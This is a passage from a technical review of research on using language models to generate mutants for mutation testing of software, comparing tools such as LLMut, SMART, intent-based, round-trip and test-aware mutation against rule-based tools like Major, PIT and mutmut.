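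In the leap-year example, the mutant that always answers "not a leap year" is enough for the missing 400 rule to count as detected. But the test for 2024 would have killed this mutant before the programmer thought of testing 2000, so the mutant could not have revealed that a test for 2000 was missing. The calendar mutant reveals a missing test, but it lowers the coupling rate because no test kills it.

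Many mutants in the study were easy to kill, like the one that always gives the same answer. Tests unrelated to the bug also killed about three-quarters of the coupled mutants from LLMut with DeepSeek-V3, and about the same share of those from Major. Mutants that are easier to kill may raise the coupling rate. In a small experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o for mutants that combined several changes. The coupling rate rose from 38% to 51%, but the detection rate and the reported Ochiai average did not change. This is probably because a mutant with more changes makes more tests fail, so a bug-triggering test is more likely to be among them.

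One of the study's examples shows the same problem. In a charting library, GPT wrote a mutant based on the assumption that a variable named `rightBlock` would have a related `leftBlock`. The original bug-triggering test does not kill this mutant, so Wang, Chen and colleagues present it as useful for improving the tests, but it does not count as coupled for the same reason. They also say that traditional tools could not make it, but the name-swapping operators of Allamanis and colleagues probably could if the change only swaps one variable for the other.

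A more direct check uses the test suite as it was before developers discovered the bug, as Just et al. and Petrović et al. did for operator mutants. The 851-bug study did not include this comparison, but it does report the share of mutants that only bug-triggering tests kill and that would have survived without them.

| Tool and model | Killed only by bug-triggering tests | Survive every test | Share of earlier survivors that the bug-triggering tests kill |
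|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 11.9% | 45.9% | 21% |
| Major | 10.7% | 47.9% | 18% |
| BugFarm, DeepSeek-V3 | 10.7% | 21.3% | 33% |
| LLMorpheus, DeepSeek-V3 | 13.6% | 24.1% | 36% |
| LLMut, GPT-4o | 8.0% | 26.3% | 23% |
| LLMut, DeepSeek-V3 | 13.1% | 25.1% | 34% |

LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 is 12 percentage points ahead of Major on the coupling rate, but only about two points ahead on mutants that would have revealed the missing test. With GPT-4o, it falls behind both rule-based tools.

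The last column is more favourable to the models. It shows the share of mutants surviving the earlier suite that the missing tests kill, with the number of survivors estimated by adding the first two columns. A developer who picked a survivor at random would have had about a one in three chance of choosing a relevant mutant among those from LLMut with DeepSeek-V3, and about a one in five chance among those from Major. The higher chance could save time, although the other survivors might lead to different useful tests, and the developer would first have to know which few lines to mutate.

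These figures count mutants, so they do not measure the share of bugs that had at least one such mutant. That share was 70% for operator mutants at Google, under a stricter definition that requires the mutant to exist in both the buggy and the fixed code.

The study also cannot show whether model-written mutants expose weaknesses that remain after a suite has killed every killable operator mutant, because its suites missed almost half of Major's mutants and very few of those were equivalent. The researchers left subsumption, which would help answer this question, for later work.

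### Adding the tests to the prompt

One version of LLMut's prompt included the method's existing tests. On the 306-bug subset, this slightly lowered the coupling rate, from 52.2% to 49.7% with GPT-4o and from 53.2% to 50.0% with DeepSeek-V3. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that including tests does not help a model write better mutants.

But a lower coupling rate does not show that the tests were useless, because the rate would also fall if a model used the tests to write mutants that survive. The mutation scores are more informative. With the tests in the prompt, the share of mutants that survived fell from 23% to 20% for GPT-4o and rose from 24% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3, so neither model made much use of the tests to write mutants that survive.

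The prompt supplied the tests as background but did not ask the model to write mutants that pass them. That instruction may be important, because *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports many more confirmed surviving faults from test-aware mutants than from mutants written without the tests.

### SMART: learning from real bugs

Wang, Deng and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, tried to make model-written mutants resemble real bugs even more closely. Their tool, SMART, came out in 2026 and works in three steps:

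1. It divides a method into chunks, following the boundaries of loops, conditions and error-handling blocks. The model sees the whole method but changes only one chunk at a time.
2. It searches 130,000 bug fixes from open-source Java projects for code similar to the chunk, and adds the six closest to the prompt as examples. To measure similarity, it uses a model called CodeT5 to turn each piece of code into a list of numbers, then calculates the distance between the lists.
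3. It passes the prompt to a model that the researchers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on 13,760 mutants from the earlier study. All of these mutants were coupled to real bugs.

In one example, the chunk contained a call to `getRowCount`. SMART found an old bug in which a programmer had confused rows with columns, and the model replaced the call with `getColumnCount`.

The SMART study used 701 Defects4J bugs and 1,290 ConDefects bugs. Averaged over several models, SMART detected 92.6% of them, compared with 57.9% for LLMut and 32.0% for LLMorpheus. Part of the gap arose because the models often returned far fewer mutants than LLMut's prompt requested. On Defects4J, GPT-4o returned only 6,519 of the 46,873 mutants LLMut requested, and these detected 30% of the bugs. LLMut with GPT-4o had detected 90% in the earlier study, where the requests covered only a few lines around each bug.

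Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, allows a fairer comparison because it returned similar numbers of mutants with both tools on Defects4J:

| Qwen-2.5-32B | Defects4J, LLMut | Defects4J, SMART | ConDefects, LLMut | ConDefects, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants returned | 23,708 | 23,083 | 25,265 | 20,828 |
| Bugs detected | 77.8% | 92.9% | 80.6% | 94.5% |
| Coupling rate | 37.3% | 42.8% | 66.0% | 72.4% |
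| Mutants that survived | 33.5% | 24.0% | 18.8% | 12.6% |

SMART matched more bugs, but fewer of its mutants survived. One reason may be that a mutant could enter the training set only if a bug-triggering test killed it, so the set contained no examples of mutants that survive. Chunking and the retrieved examples may also have contributed. When the researchers tested the parts of SMART separately, chunking improved the results most, and adding the retrieved examples to chunking helped little.

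Fine-tuning made small models competitive. A fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters detected 92.7% of the Defects4J bugs and 95.7% of the ConDefects bugs. GPT-4o, given SMART's chunks and examples but no fine-tuning, detected 89.4% and 78.8%. To limit leakage, the researchers took the training mutants from two Defects4J projects and left those projects out of the evaluation. At most 2.6% of the mutants on Defects4J, and fewer than 0.3% on ConDefects, were exact copies of the real bugs.

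Wang, Deng and colleagues compared SMART only with other model-based tools, so their results do not show whether it finds more gaps in a test suite than Major or PIT. They also tested it on two tasks where resemblance to real bugs is more directly useful. The first was fault localisation, in which a tool uses mutants of a buggy program to work out which statement is wrong. With Qwen-2.5-32B, one common method ranked a faulty statement first for 129 Defects4J bugs when it used SMART's mutants, compared with 107 when it used LLMut's. The second was ordering existing tests to find bugs sooner, where SMART did better than LLMut on Defects4J but slightly worse on ConDefects.

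## Mutating the description instead of the code

The tools described so far start from correct code and change part of it, so most of the faults they introduce resemble slips. A programmer can also go wrong before writing any code, by misreading what the program should do. In *Semantic mutation testing*, Clark, Dan and Hierons (2013) tried to imitate misunderstandings by changing the rules of the programming language instead of the program, as if the programmer had misunderstood how C works. But they noted that when programmers work directly from an informal description, their possible misunderstandings are hard to capture.

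Language models make it easier to mutate the description because they can turn an informal description into a program. In intent-based mutation, a tool alters the description and a model implements the altered version. Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis introduced the method in *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, presented at a workshop in April 2025. They use "intent" to mean a plain-English account of what the code should do.

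### From one changed word to a different function

The tool hides one word of the description at a time, and BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, supplies a replacement. µBERT does the same with code. GPT-3.5 then writes a program for each altered description. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for ten implementations of the unaltered description. Any faults in these are GPT-3.5's own mistakes.

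In one example, the description asks for a function that sorts the values at the even positions of a list and leaves the odd positions alone. Positions count from 0, so `[5, 6, 3, 4]` should become `[3, 6, 5, 4]`. BERT changed one "even" in the description to "odd". The new description contradicts itself because it requires the odd positions to keep their values and also to hold the sorted values from the even positions. GPT-3.5 resolved the contradiction by writing a function that leaves the even positions alone and sorts the values at the odd ones.

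Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis describe the result as the exact opposite of the original, but the code they print has a second fault. It adds the sorted values to the end of the list instead of putting them back in their places, so it returns `[5, 3, 4, 6]` rather than `[5, 4, 3, 6]`. This fault does not follow from the altered description, so the mutant combines a misread requirement with an ordinary programming mistake. Almost any list of three or more numbers exposes the mutant.

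Adding contradictions to a task description is a good way to produce faulty programs. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) measured how well models write code from flawed task descriptions. With contradictory descriptions, the share of programs from the small model CodeLlama 7B that ran but gave wrong answers rose from 38% to 54%. With incomplete descriptions, the share fell slightly, to 36%, because more of the programs failed to run.

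Intent-based mutation could also produce the calendar mutant. If the tool changed "every year from 1 onwards" to "every year from 1582 onwards" in the description, a model might apply the simpler rule to earlier years.

### The experiment on 29 programs

Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis tested the method on Java versions of problems from HumanEval, a collection of 164 short programming exercises. Each exercise has a description, a correct solution and tests. They added tests from HumanEval+, an extended version, for an average of 659 tests per program. They kept 29 programs and also ran µBERT on the correct solutions.

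| | Altered descriptions | Unaltered descriptions | µBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants generated | 2,357 | 290 | 3,608 |
| Compiled | 91% | 81% | 28% |
| Killed by at least one test | 1,524 | 211 | 879 |
| Compiled and survived every test | 620 | 24 | 117 |
| Average share of tests that kill a killable mutant | 47% | 46% | 40% |
| Average difference from the original, in tokens | 69 | 63 | 1.3 |
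| Average BLEU distance from the original | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

BLEU measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share. BLEU distance is one minus that score, so 0 means identical code. The intent mutants are much further from the original than µBERT's, which Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis take as a sign of complexity. But GPT-3.5 was not given the original solution, so even a correct program would usually look very different from it. A killable intent mutant also fails almost half the tests on average, so the faults are not especially subtle.

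The researchers then grouped each method's mutants by the exact set of tests that killed them. The 1,524 killable mutants from altered descriptions formed 236 groups, while µBERT's 879 formed 413. For 64% of the 236 groups, neither of the other two methods produced a mutant killed by the same set of tests. The figure was 83% for µBERT and 25% for unaltered descriptions.

A mutant can have a unique set of killing tests and still be easy to catch, so this doesn't show that intent mutants reveal weaknesses in test suites that µBERT's mutants miss, though the next experiment comes closer to showing it.

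### Killing one method's mutants and trying the others

For each program, the researchers did the following:

1. They pooled the killable mutants from all three methods and kept only the subsuming ones, so that large numbers of redundant mutants would not inflate the scores. This was the reference set.
2. They chose one method and picked tests at random, keeping a test only if it killed another of that method's mutants. They stopped when the tests killed all of them.
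3. They ran these tests on the reference set and recorded the share of mutants killed.
4. They repeated the selection 100 times for each method.

Tests chosen with altered descriptions killed an average of 81.7% of the reference set. Tests chosen with µBERT killed 77%, and tests chosen with unaltered descriptions killed 66%.

The paper's two headline figures measure different things. According to the abstract, traditional mutants (here µBERT's) do not subsume 55% of the intent mutants. The paper does not show the calculation. If no µBERT mutant subsumes a given intent mutant, every µBERT mutant fails at least one of the available tests that the intent mutant passes. Together, those tests kill all of µBERT's mutants and miss the intent mutant. The 55% is therefore the share of intent mutants that could escape some suite with a perfect score on µBERT's mutants. It does not measure how often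 they would escape.

The second figure, 23%, does measure how often tests miss mutants. In the paper's results, it is the share of the whole reference set that the µBERT tests missed, although the introduction describes it as the share of subsuming intent mutants that tests for traditional mutants cannot detect. About 40% of the reference set came from µBERT, and the µBERT tests kill all of those mutants by design, so every mutant they missed was an intent mutant. Intent mutants made up the other 60% or so of the set, so the tests missed roughly 38% of them.

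Conversely, tests that killed every mutant from altered descriptions missed 18.3% of the reference set, or roughly 39% of the mutants from the other two methods, most of which were µBERT's. Each approach therefore missed about as much as the other.

Results also varied widely between programs. The µBERT tests killed more than 90% of the reference set on 19 of the 29 programs, but less than half on eight. Tests chosen with altered descriptions killed more than 90% on 17 programs and less than half on only two.

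### µBERT as a substitute for mutation operators

This design almost directly tests the claim that model-written mutants survive tests that already kill every killable operator mutant. Every mutant in the reference set fails at least one HumanEval+ test, so each is a real fault and not an equivalent mutant. The design's weak point is its comparison tool, µBERT, whose mutants Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis call traditional even though a language model wrote them too.

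They argue that µBERT is at least as strong as conventional mutation testing, and some evidence supports this. Khanfir and colleagues simulated a developer who writes tests until every mutant from a tool is killed. Of 457 real Java bugs, these tests found about 83% when the mutants came from µBERT and 65% when they came from PIT's full set of operators. In the HumanEval experiment, µBERT's changes were also about as small as those made by a mutation operator.

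But a tool that finds more bugs on average can still miss mutants that operators would make. Khanfir and colleagues gave each tool the same number of mutants and counted only bugs found in at least 90% of simulations. µBERT found 50 bugs that PIT's full set missed, and PIT found 59 that µBERT missed. Tests for operator mutants might have killed some of the intent mutants that escaped µBERT's tests, but the experiment can't show how many.

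The number of mutants also differed, with an average of 53 killable mutants per program from altered descriptions and 30 from µBERT. A larger set usually requires more tests, which have more chances to kill other mutants. The researchers did not adjust for this difference.

The choice of programs also favours intent mutants. To be included, a program needed at least five killable mutants from each method. GPT-3.5 had only ten attempts at each unaltered description, so at least half of those attempts must have been wrong. The selected exercises were unusually hard for the model, so many of the faults blamed on an altered word may have been mistakes it would have made anyway. Of the programs that compiled, a larger share failed with unaltered descriptions (90%) than with altered ones (71%).

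These shares are uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. If 90% of the compiled programs failed, each on 46% of the tests, the average failure rate across all of them should be about 41%, but the paper reports 9%.

GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes of its own, so its mutants would follow the altered descriptions more closely. It might produce fewer mutants, but they would better resemble code written from a misread requirement.

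Tests chosen with mutants still miss some faults written by newer models. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to implement both original and deliberately flawed task descriptions. They collected 73,785 faulty programs. Most were easy to catch, so they kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of the tests exposed, and then only the hardest to catch for each model and task, which left 6,066.

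They then used a model to generate a pool of tests and selected suites from it that killed as many conventional mutants as the whole pool did. On average, these suites exposed 32% of the faults. The whole pool exposed about 46%, averaged over the four benchmarks, so the suites missed roughly three in ten of the faults that the available tests could have revealed. Suites chosen only to execute every statement that the pool reached did about as well, exposing 33%. The faults were unusually hard, but the result suggests that killing conventional mutants gives little protection against faults of this kind.

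### From code to a description and back

Intent-based mutation needs a description, which real code often lacks. In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026) examined five Python projects and found that only 34% of methods had a documentation comment. Their tool asks GPT-4o mini to describe a method and then rewrite it from that description, which introduces faults where details are lost.

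In one example, a function turns text into a comment by putting `#` in front of it. It adds a space after the `#` unless the text starts with one of a few characters, such as `!` or `%`. The model's description left out the exact characters, so when the model rewrote the function from that description, it used `-`, `=` and `*`. For the text `!/bin/sh`, the original returns `#!/bin/sh`, while the mutant returns `# !/bin/sh`.

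The researchers tried four versions of the technique. They asked for either a broad description of a method's purpose or a precise one with implementation details, and either left the description unchanged or had the model alter some words. Each version produced ten mutants for each of 40 methods with known bugs. For comparison, the researchers reimplemented the mutation operators of MutPy, a standard Python tool.

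| | Survived all tests | Killed, but crashed when run | Killed and ran normally | Unique killing tests, among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad description | 0.3% | 28.7% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
| Precise description | 2.0% | 32.8% | 65.5% | 24.3% |
| Broad, then altered | 0% | 33.0% | 66.5% | 33.3% |
| Precise, then altered | 1.5% | 47.8% | 50.5% | 40.9% |
| MutPy's operators | 17.9% | 10.1% | 72.0% | 45.8% |

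The round-trip mutants had more varied code than the operator mutants, but less varied behaviour. More of them crashed, and more failed exactly the same tests as another mutant. Almost none survived the full test suite, which combined the developers' tests with generated ones and covered about 90% or more of the code. Some of the surviving operator mutants were probably equivalent, but very few round-trip mutants survived that could point to a missing test in a strong suite.

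Round-trip mutants were more useful for building a small suite from nothing. Hamidi, Richter and colleagues simulated a developer who does not know about the bug, so they made the mutants from the buggy code. The simulation repeatedly picked a surviving mutant at random and added a test that killed it, until the available tests could kill no more mutants. A bug counted as detected once an added test exposed it. With four tests, round-trip mutants led to about 4.3 times as many detected bugs as operator mutants. With 30 tests, the ratio was 1.7.

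Round-trip mutants lost their lead as the suites grew, levelling off at 44.6% of the bugs, while operator mutants reached 74.5% after about 60 tests. The simulation soon ran out of round-trip mutants to kill because so many of them failed the same tests. The limit of ten mutants per method probably contributed.

The researchers got the best results from precise, unaltered descriptions, contrary to what they had expected from the earlier work. They suspect that altered descriptions led to too many crashes. In the HumanEval experiment, altered descriptions had done better, but they had also supplied about seven times as many killable mutants. With equal numbers of mutants, the model's own translation mistakes were more useful than deliberate changes to the wording.

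### Altered proposals for large systems

Both experiments used short functions or single methods. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to large software systems such as Kubernetes and the main implementation of Python. Its 100 tasks test whether AI coding systems can carry out enhancement proposals, the documents in which developers set out a major change. The proposals average about 5,000 words.

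Peng and colleagues checked the tests that grade the answers by altering one section of a proposal at a time. They removed a feature, changed a required value or condition, or changed how the program should carry out a step. A model then modified the correct solution to match the altered proposal. Starting from a correct solution avoids many of the accidental mistakes of writing a program from scratch. Each mutant had to pass the project's regression tests, which check existing features, and come with a specific scenario in which it violated the original proposal. Models and human experts reviewed the results.

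The original tests for the new features killed 1,031 of the 1,688 mutants, or 61%. The other 657 were faulty solutions that passed those tests. After the researchers added 754 tests, most of them written to kill particular surviving mutants, the suites killed 96%.

These numbers are strong evidence that altered descriptions can produce real faults that survive a checker. They are weaker evidence about mutation operators, because Peng and colleagues did not run the same tests on operator mutants. The original tests executed an average of only 60% of the lines in the correct solutions, so a coverage tool might have revealed some of the same gaps.

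## Showing the model the tests it must pass

In test-aware mutation, a language model is given a program's existing tests and writes a fault that passes them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, by Nils Kiele and four colleagues at the University of Calgary, measured how much the tests help. With the tests in its prompt, the best model wrote a real fault that passed them for 144 of 164 programming exercises. With a matching prompt that left out the tests, it did so for 20. The 851-bug study had found no such gain from adding tests, but its prompt did not include an instruction to get past them.

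### One mutant per exercise

Kiele and colleagues used the 164 HumanEval exercises and 378 from MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. The exercises' original tests, called base tests, stand in for the tests a developer has already written. HumanEval has 7.7 base tests per exercise on average and MBPP has three.

The reference tests came from EvalPlus, a project that gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests and MBPP about 35 times as many. To build the HumanEval part, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*) showed ChatGPT a correct solution and some existing tests and asked for difficult inputs, about 30 per exercise. A program then made small random changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or removing an item from a list, to produce about 1,000 more for each exercise. The correct solution supplied the expected answers.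 For 83 exercises, the researchers also wrote conditions to exclude invalid inputs.

The mutant-writing model saw the description, the correct solution and the base tests, but not the reference tests. It had to look for valid inputs that the base tests did not cover, plan a small change, and work through each base test in its reasoning to check that the mutant would pass. It could not run code. The prompt also ruled out obvious crashes, complete rewrites and arbitrary "magic numbers". Without the last rule, the model could pick one untested input and make the mutant return a wrong answer for it.

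Each mutant had one of four outcomes. The examples assume that the leap-year function has its first three tests and that the reference tests add the year 2000.

| Outcome | Meaning | Leap-year example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | The mutant does not compile, or it times out on the base tests | A missing bracket |
| Rejected | It runs, but a base test kills it | Always answering "not a leap year" |
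| Confirmed fault | It passes the base tests, but a reference test kills it | Leaving out the 400 rule |
| Undetected | It passes both sets of tests | `y % 4 <= 0`, which is equivalent, or the calendar mutant, which is not |

For comparison, the researchers used a second prompt without the base tests. The model could still see some of them, because HumanEval's descriptions often contain worked examples that are also base tests. For example, one exercise asks how often the digit 7 appears in certain numbers, and its description includes three of its eight base tests.

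They also ran mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python, with its default settings. It made about 17 mutants per HumanEval exercise and nine per MBPP exercise, while each model wrote only one per exercise for each prompt.

### Results with and without the tests

The table gives the share of mutants that were confirmed faults.

| | HumanEval, tests shown | HumanEval, no tests | MBPP, tests shown | MBPP, no tests |
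|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.8% | 12.2% | 79.1% | 23.0% |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 81.1% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 20.7% | 72.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.5% | 17.1% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 31.7% | 5.5% | 38.9% | 9.5% |
| mutmut | | 4.4% | | 5.7% |

Without the tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro easily wrote faults on HumanEval, but the base tests killed 143 of its 164 mutants. Of the 21 survivors, 20 were confirmed faults. When the prompt included the tests, the base tests killed only four mutants, and 144 of the 153 survivors were confirmed faults. Including the tests therefore helped the model write mutants that passed them, and the survivors were about as likely as before to be real faults.

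Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B when it had no tests to work from. A stronger model is presumably no better at guessing which inputs a developer forgot. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first once the models could see the tests, probably because the task then depended on predicting what a piece of code would do. GPT 4.1 Mini often predicted this incorrectly. The base tests killed 45 of its HumanEval mutants even though it had seen those tests, and another 48 mutants passed both sets of tests.

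A more rigid version of the prompt, which made the model fill in a template listing two or three blind spots, usually gave worse results. On HumanEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 79.3% and GPT 4.1 Mini to 16.5%. But with both versions, every model produced more confirmed faults when it was shown the tests than when it wasn't.

The exercises and the EvalPlus tests have been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. But that can't be the main reason for the gain, since the same models did poorly without the tests in the prompt.

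Showing the model the tests did not clearly make its faults subtler. Kiele and colleagues measured subtlety as the share of reference tests that a confirmed fault fails, so a lower share means a subtler fault. The median was roughly 10% to 30% for test-aware mutants, depending on the model, and in a similar range for faults written without tests. The researchers could not say whether the models' faults were more or less subtle than mutmut's.

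This measure is also a poor guide to whether operator mutants would expose the same gap. Suppose the reference tests for the leap-year function cover every year from 1 to 3000. The calendar mutant fails 12 of them and the 401 mutant, which is the operator mutant, fails seven, so the 401 mutant counts as subtler. But a test for the year 2000 kills the 401 mutant and misses the calendar mutant.

### Up to three attempts

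In a further experiment, the two Gemini models could retry up to twice. If a mutant was invalid, they received the error message. If a base test killed it, they received the input, the mutant's output and the correct output. If it passed both sets of tests, they received a prompt to try a different approach.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Confirmed faults, one attempt | Confirmed faults, up to three | Average attempts |
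|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, tests shown | 87.8% | 98.2% | 1.19 |
| HumanEval, no tests | 12.2% | 83.5% | 2.27 |
| MBPP, tests shown | 79.1% | 96.8% | 1.24 |
| MBPP, no tests | 23.0% | 89.4% | 1.94 |

The prompt without tests nearly caught up, but each rejected mutant revealed a base test and its expected answer, which the other prompt supplied at the start. The result therefore supports the main finding that models need to know what the tests check, which they can learn from the prompt or from failed attempts. Other systems extend this feedback by having a mutant writer and a test writer respond to each other over several rounds, as in *Test vs Mutant*.

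The final success rates somewhat overstate how well the model would do for a developer, who would not have the reference tests. A model told to try a different approach after an undetected mutant benefits from those tests, since only they can show that the mutant was not a confirmed fault.

### Mutants that passed the reference tests too

With the tests shown, Gemini 3.1 Pro's single attempts produced 65 undetected mutants, nine on HumanEval and 56 on MBPP. One of the researchers examined them all by hand and classified 49 as real faults that the EvalPlus tests missed, nine as equivalent and seven as ambiguous. Of the nine equivalent mutants, one had only cosmetic changes, five reached the same result by a different procedure, and three gave wrong answers only for inputs that the description excludes.

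Seven of the 49 real faults were on HumanEval. Adding them to the confirmed faults raises the model's total to 151 of 164 exercises, or 92%. On MBPP, the total rises to 341 of 378, or 90%. But nobody else checked the classification, and some cases are debatable.

HumanEval exercise 18 is one of the 49. It asks how many times one string occurs in another, counting overlaps, so `aa` occurs three times in `aaaa`. The correct solution tries every position where the substring could start:

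`for i in range(len(string) - len(substring) + 1):`

The solution adds one to the count at each position where the text matches the substring. An empty substring matches everywhere, including after the last character, so the solution returns 4 for `abc`. Neither the base tests nor the EvalPlus tests include an empty substring, so a mutant that returned 0 in this case would pass them all.

The description does not specify the answer for an empty substring, so another reviewer might have called this fault ambiguous. MBPP exercise 87 received that label. It asks for a function that merges three dictionaries but does not specify which value to keep when they share a key.

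An ordinary operator mutant exposes the same gap. If `+ 1` becomes `+ 2`, the loop tries one position too many. The text remaining there is one character too short to match a non-empty substring, but an empty substring still matches and makes the count one too high. Only a test with an empty substring can kill this mutant, and any such test also kills the mutant that returns 0.

mutmut changes numbers in the code, so it probably made the `+ 2` mutant as well. If so, the mutant is one of the 179 from mutmut on HumanEval that passed both sets of tests. Kiele and colleagues reviewed only the model's undetected mutants, so some of mutmut's may also be real faults that nobody has counted.

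### Yield per mutant and gaps found

The percentages for mutmut and the models measure yield, the number of confirmed faults divided by the number of mutants. Yield matters to anyone who has to run or read the mutants, but it does not show how many weaknesses a tool finds. Nine of the 41 operator mutants survive the first three leap-year tests and are real faults, a yield of 22%. A model that writes a single mutant without the 400 rule has a yield of 100%, but it reveals the same gap in the tests as those nine.

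A rough way to count gaps is to count the exercises with at least one confirmed fault. For the models this is simple, because each wrote one mutant per exercise, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 144 confirmed faults lie in 144 different exercises. For mutmut, the paper gives only the totals:

| mutmut | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants | 2,841 | 3,427 |
| Invalid | 1,063 | 1,516 |
| Rejected | 1,473 | 1,519 |
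| Confirmed faults | 126 | 195 |
| Undetected | 179 | 197 |

The paper does not report how many exercises mutmut's 126 confirmed faults came from, but the researchers have published their code and generated data, so it should be possible to count the exercises. The 126 faults lie in at most 126 exercises, so Gemini 3.1 Pro found gaps in at least 18 more HumanEval exercises than mutmut did. On MBPP, where Gemini had 299 confirmed faults and mutmut had 195, the difference is at least 104 exercises.

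The model's advantage could therefore be much smaller than the yields suggest. Its yield on HumanEval was 20 times mutmut's, but if each of mutmut's confirmed faults was in a different exercise, the model found gaps in only 14% more exercises than mutmut did. If mutmut's faults came two to an exercise, the model found gaps in more than twice as many exercises. For three of the five models, the HumanEval totals don't show which tool found gaps in more exercises, because those models had fewer than 126 confirmed faults.

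The distinction matters even more for the prompts without tests. Kiele and colleagues conclude that even these usually produce more valuable mutants than mutmut, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's yield was nearly three times as high. But it found gaps in only 20 HumanEval exercises. mutmut must have found gaps in more, unless its 126 confirmed faults averaged more than six per exercise. However, mutmut had about 17 attempts at each exercise, while the model had one. A model that wrote 17 different mutants per exercise would find more gaps, and might find several in the same exercise.

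A high yield does save work, because without reference tests a developer has to read the survivors to find the real faults. On HumanEval, mutmut left 305 survivors, and the reference tests confirmed 126 of them (41%) as real faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 153, and the reference tests confirmed 94% of them.

Showing the model the tests can also save computing time. GPT 5.1 Codex Mini took 29.7 seconds per HumanEval exercise, compared with 2.4 seconds for each mutmut mutant, but it needed 36.6 seconds per confirmed fault, while mutmut needed 54. On MBPP, the figures were 22.5 and about 42 seconds. These figures don't include the price of using the model. Showing the tests also reduced the number of tokens used per confirmed fault for every model except GPT 4.1 Mini, because the models wasted far fewer mutants, even though the prompts were longer.

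These are short functions with few tests, and the researchers did not vary the strength of the base tests to see when the method stops working. In a large project, the relevant tests may not fit in the prompt. *SWE-Mutation* applies a similar idea to software engineering tasks, with 2,636 mutants designed to pass the test suites that language models write.

The method also assumes that the code in the prompt is correct. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) points out that mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the original code. If that code has a bug, this requirement excludes the tests that expose it.

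### Faults that survive tests for operator mutants

The experiment was not designed to check whether test-aware mutants survive tests that kill every killable operator mutant, since the base tests missed at least 126 of those on HumanEval. In exercises where they missed one, a test written to kill it might also kill the fault the model wrote.

The totals still give a partial answer. Mutmut's confirmed faults lie in at most 126 HumanEval exercises, so it had none in at least 38. In those, the base tests already killed every mutmut mutant that the reference tests could kill. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a confirmed fault in only 20 exercises. Even if all 20 were among the 38, it produced one in at least 18 exercises where mutmut had none. On MBPP, there were at least 104 such exercises. With up to three attempts, the minimums rise to 35 on HumanEval and 171 on MBPP.

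This is evidence that the models found weaknesses that mutmut did not, but it has two limits. First, "every mutant that the reference tests could kill" leaves out killable mutants that those tests miss, such as the `+ 2` mutant in exercise 18, which none of the EvalPlus tests kill. A test written for a mutant like that could also kill the model's fault. Second, some solutions contain almost nothing for mutation operators to change, such as the HumanEval solution `return len(string)`. Base tests can easily kill all of mutmut's mutants when there are hardly any, and a tool with more operators might have exposed some of these gaps.

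For the other exercises, the closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who looked for a smaller set of tests that would catch nearly as many wrong solutions as the full HumanEval suite. They kept the base tests and added as few others as they needed to meet a chosen goal, such as killing every operator mutant that the full suite kills. EvalPlus's code makes those mutants with mutmut. They then ran each set on solutions that models had written. GPT-4 wrote 20 solutions that passed the base tests but failed the full suite.

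| Tests added to the base tests | Average tests per exercise | Wrong GPT-4 solutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 0 of 20 |
| Enough to match the full suite's code coverage | 11.3 | 4 of 20 |
| Enough to kill the same operator mutants | 11.4 | 9 of 20 |
| Enough to catch the same wrong solutions from other models | 13.8 | 16 of 20 |
| The full suite | 764 | 20 of 20 |

Tests that killed the operator mutants missed 11 of the 20 wrong solutions. For ChatGPT, they missed 10 of 16. These were ordinary mistakes, and a model trying to get wrong solutions past the tests could presumably do so at least as often. Wrong solutions from other models were a better guide to which tests to add, but they also led to more tests. Models may also tend to make the same mistakes. The numbers are small, and a different set of tests that killed the same operator mutants might have caught more or fewer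 wrong solutions.

A direct experiment could reuse most of what Kiele and colleagues built:

1. Generate operator mutants for every exercise, using more operators than mutmut has. Check by hand the ones that pass all the EvalPlus tests, and write new tests for any that are killable.
2. Set aside half of the EvalPlus tests. Add tests from the other half, and the new ones where needed, to the base tests until they kill every operator mutant known to be killable. Repeat this with different random choices.
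3. Run the existing test-aware mutants on the stronger suites. This step needs no new output from a model, and any confirmed fault that survives has escaped tests that kill all the operator mutants.
4. Show the model the stronger suites and ask for new faults, then confirm them with the tests set aside earlier. The faults in step 3 targeted the weaker base tests, so their failure to survive would not show that the model could do no better.
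5. Count exercises as well as mutants, and repeat steps 3 and 4 with suites that have the same number of extra tests chosen at random. Otherwise, a fall in the number of surviving faults might come from having more tests of any kind.

Like the intent-based experiment on HumanEval, this one should also be run in reverse, by taking tests that kill all the model's faults and counting the operator mutants they miss.

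## Meta's use of mutants to generate tests

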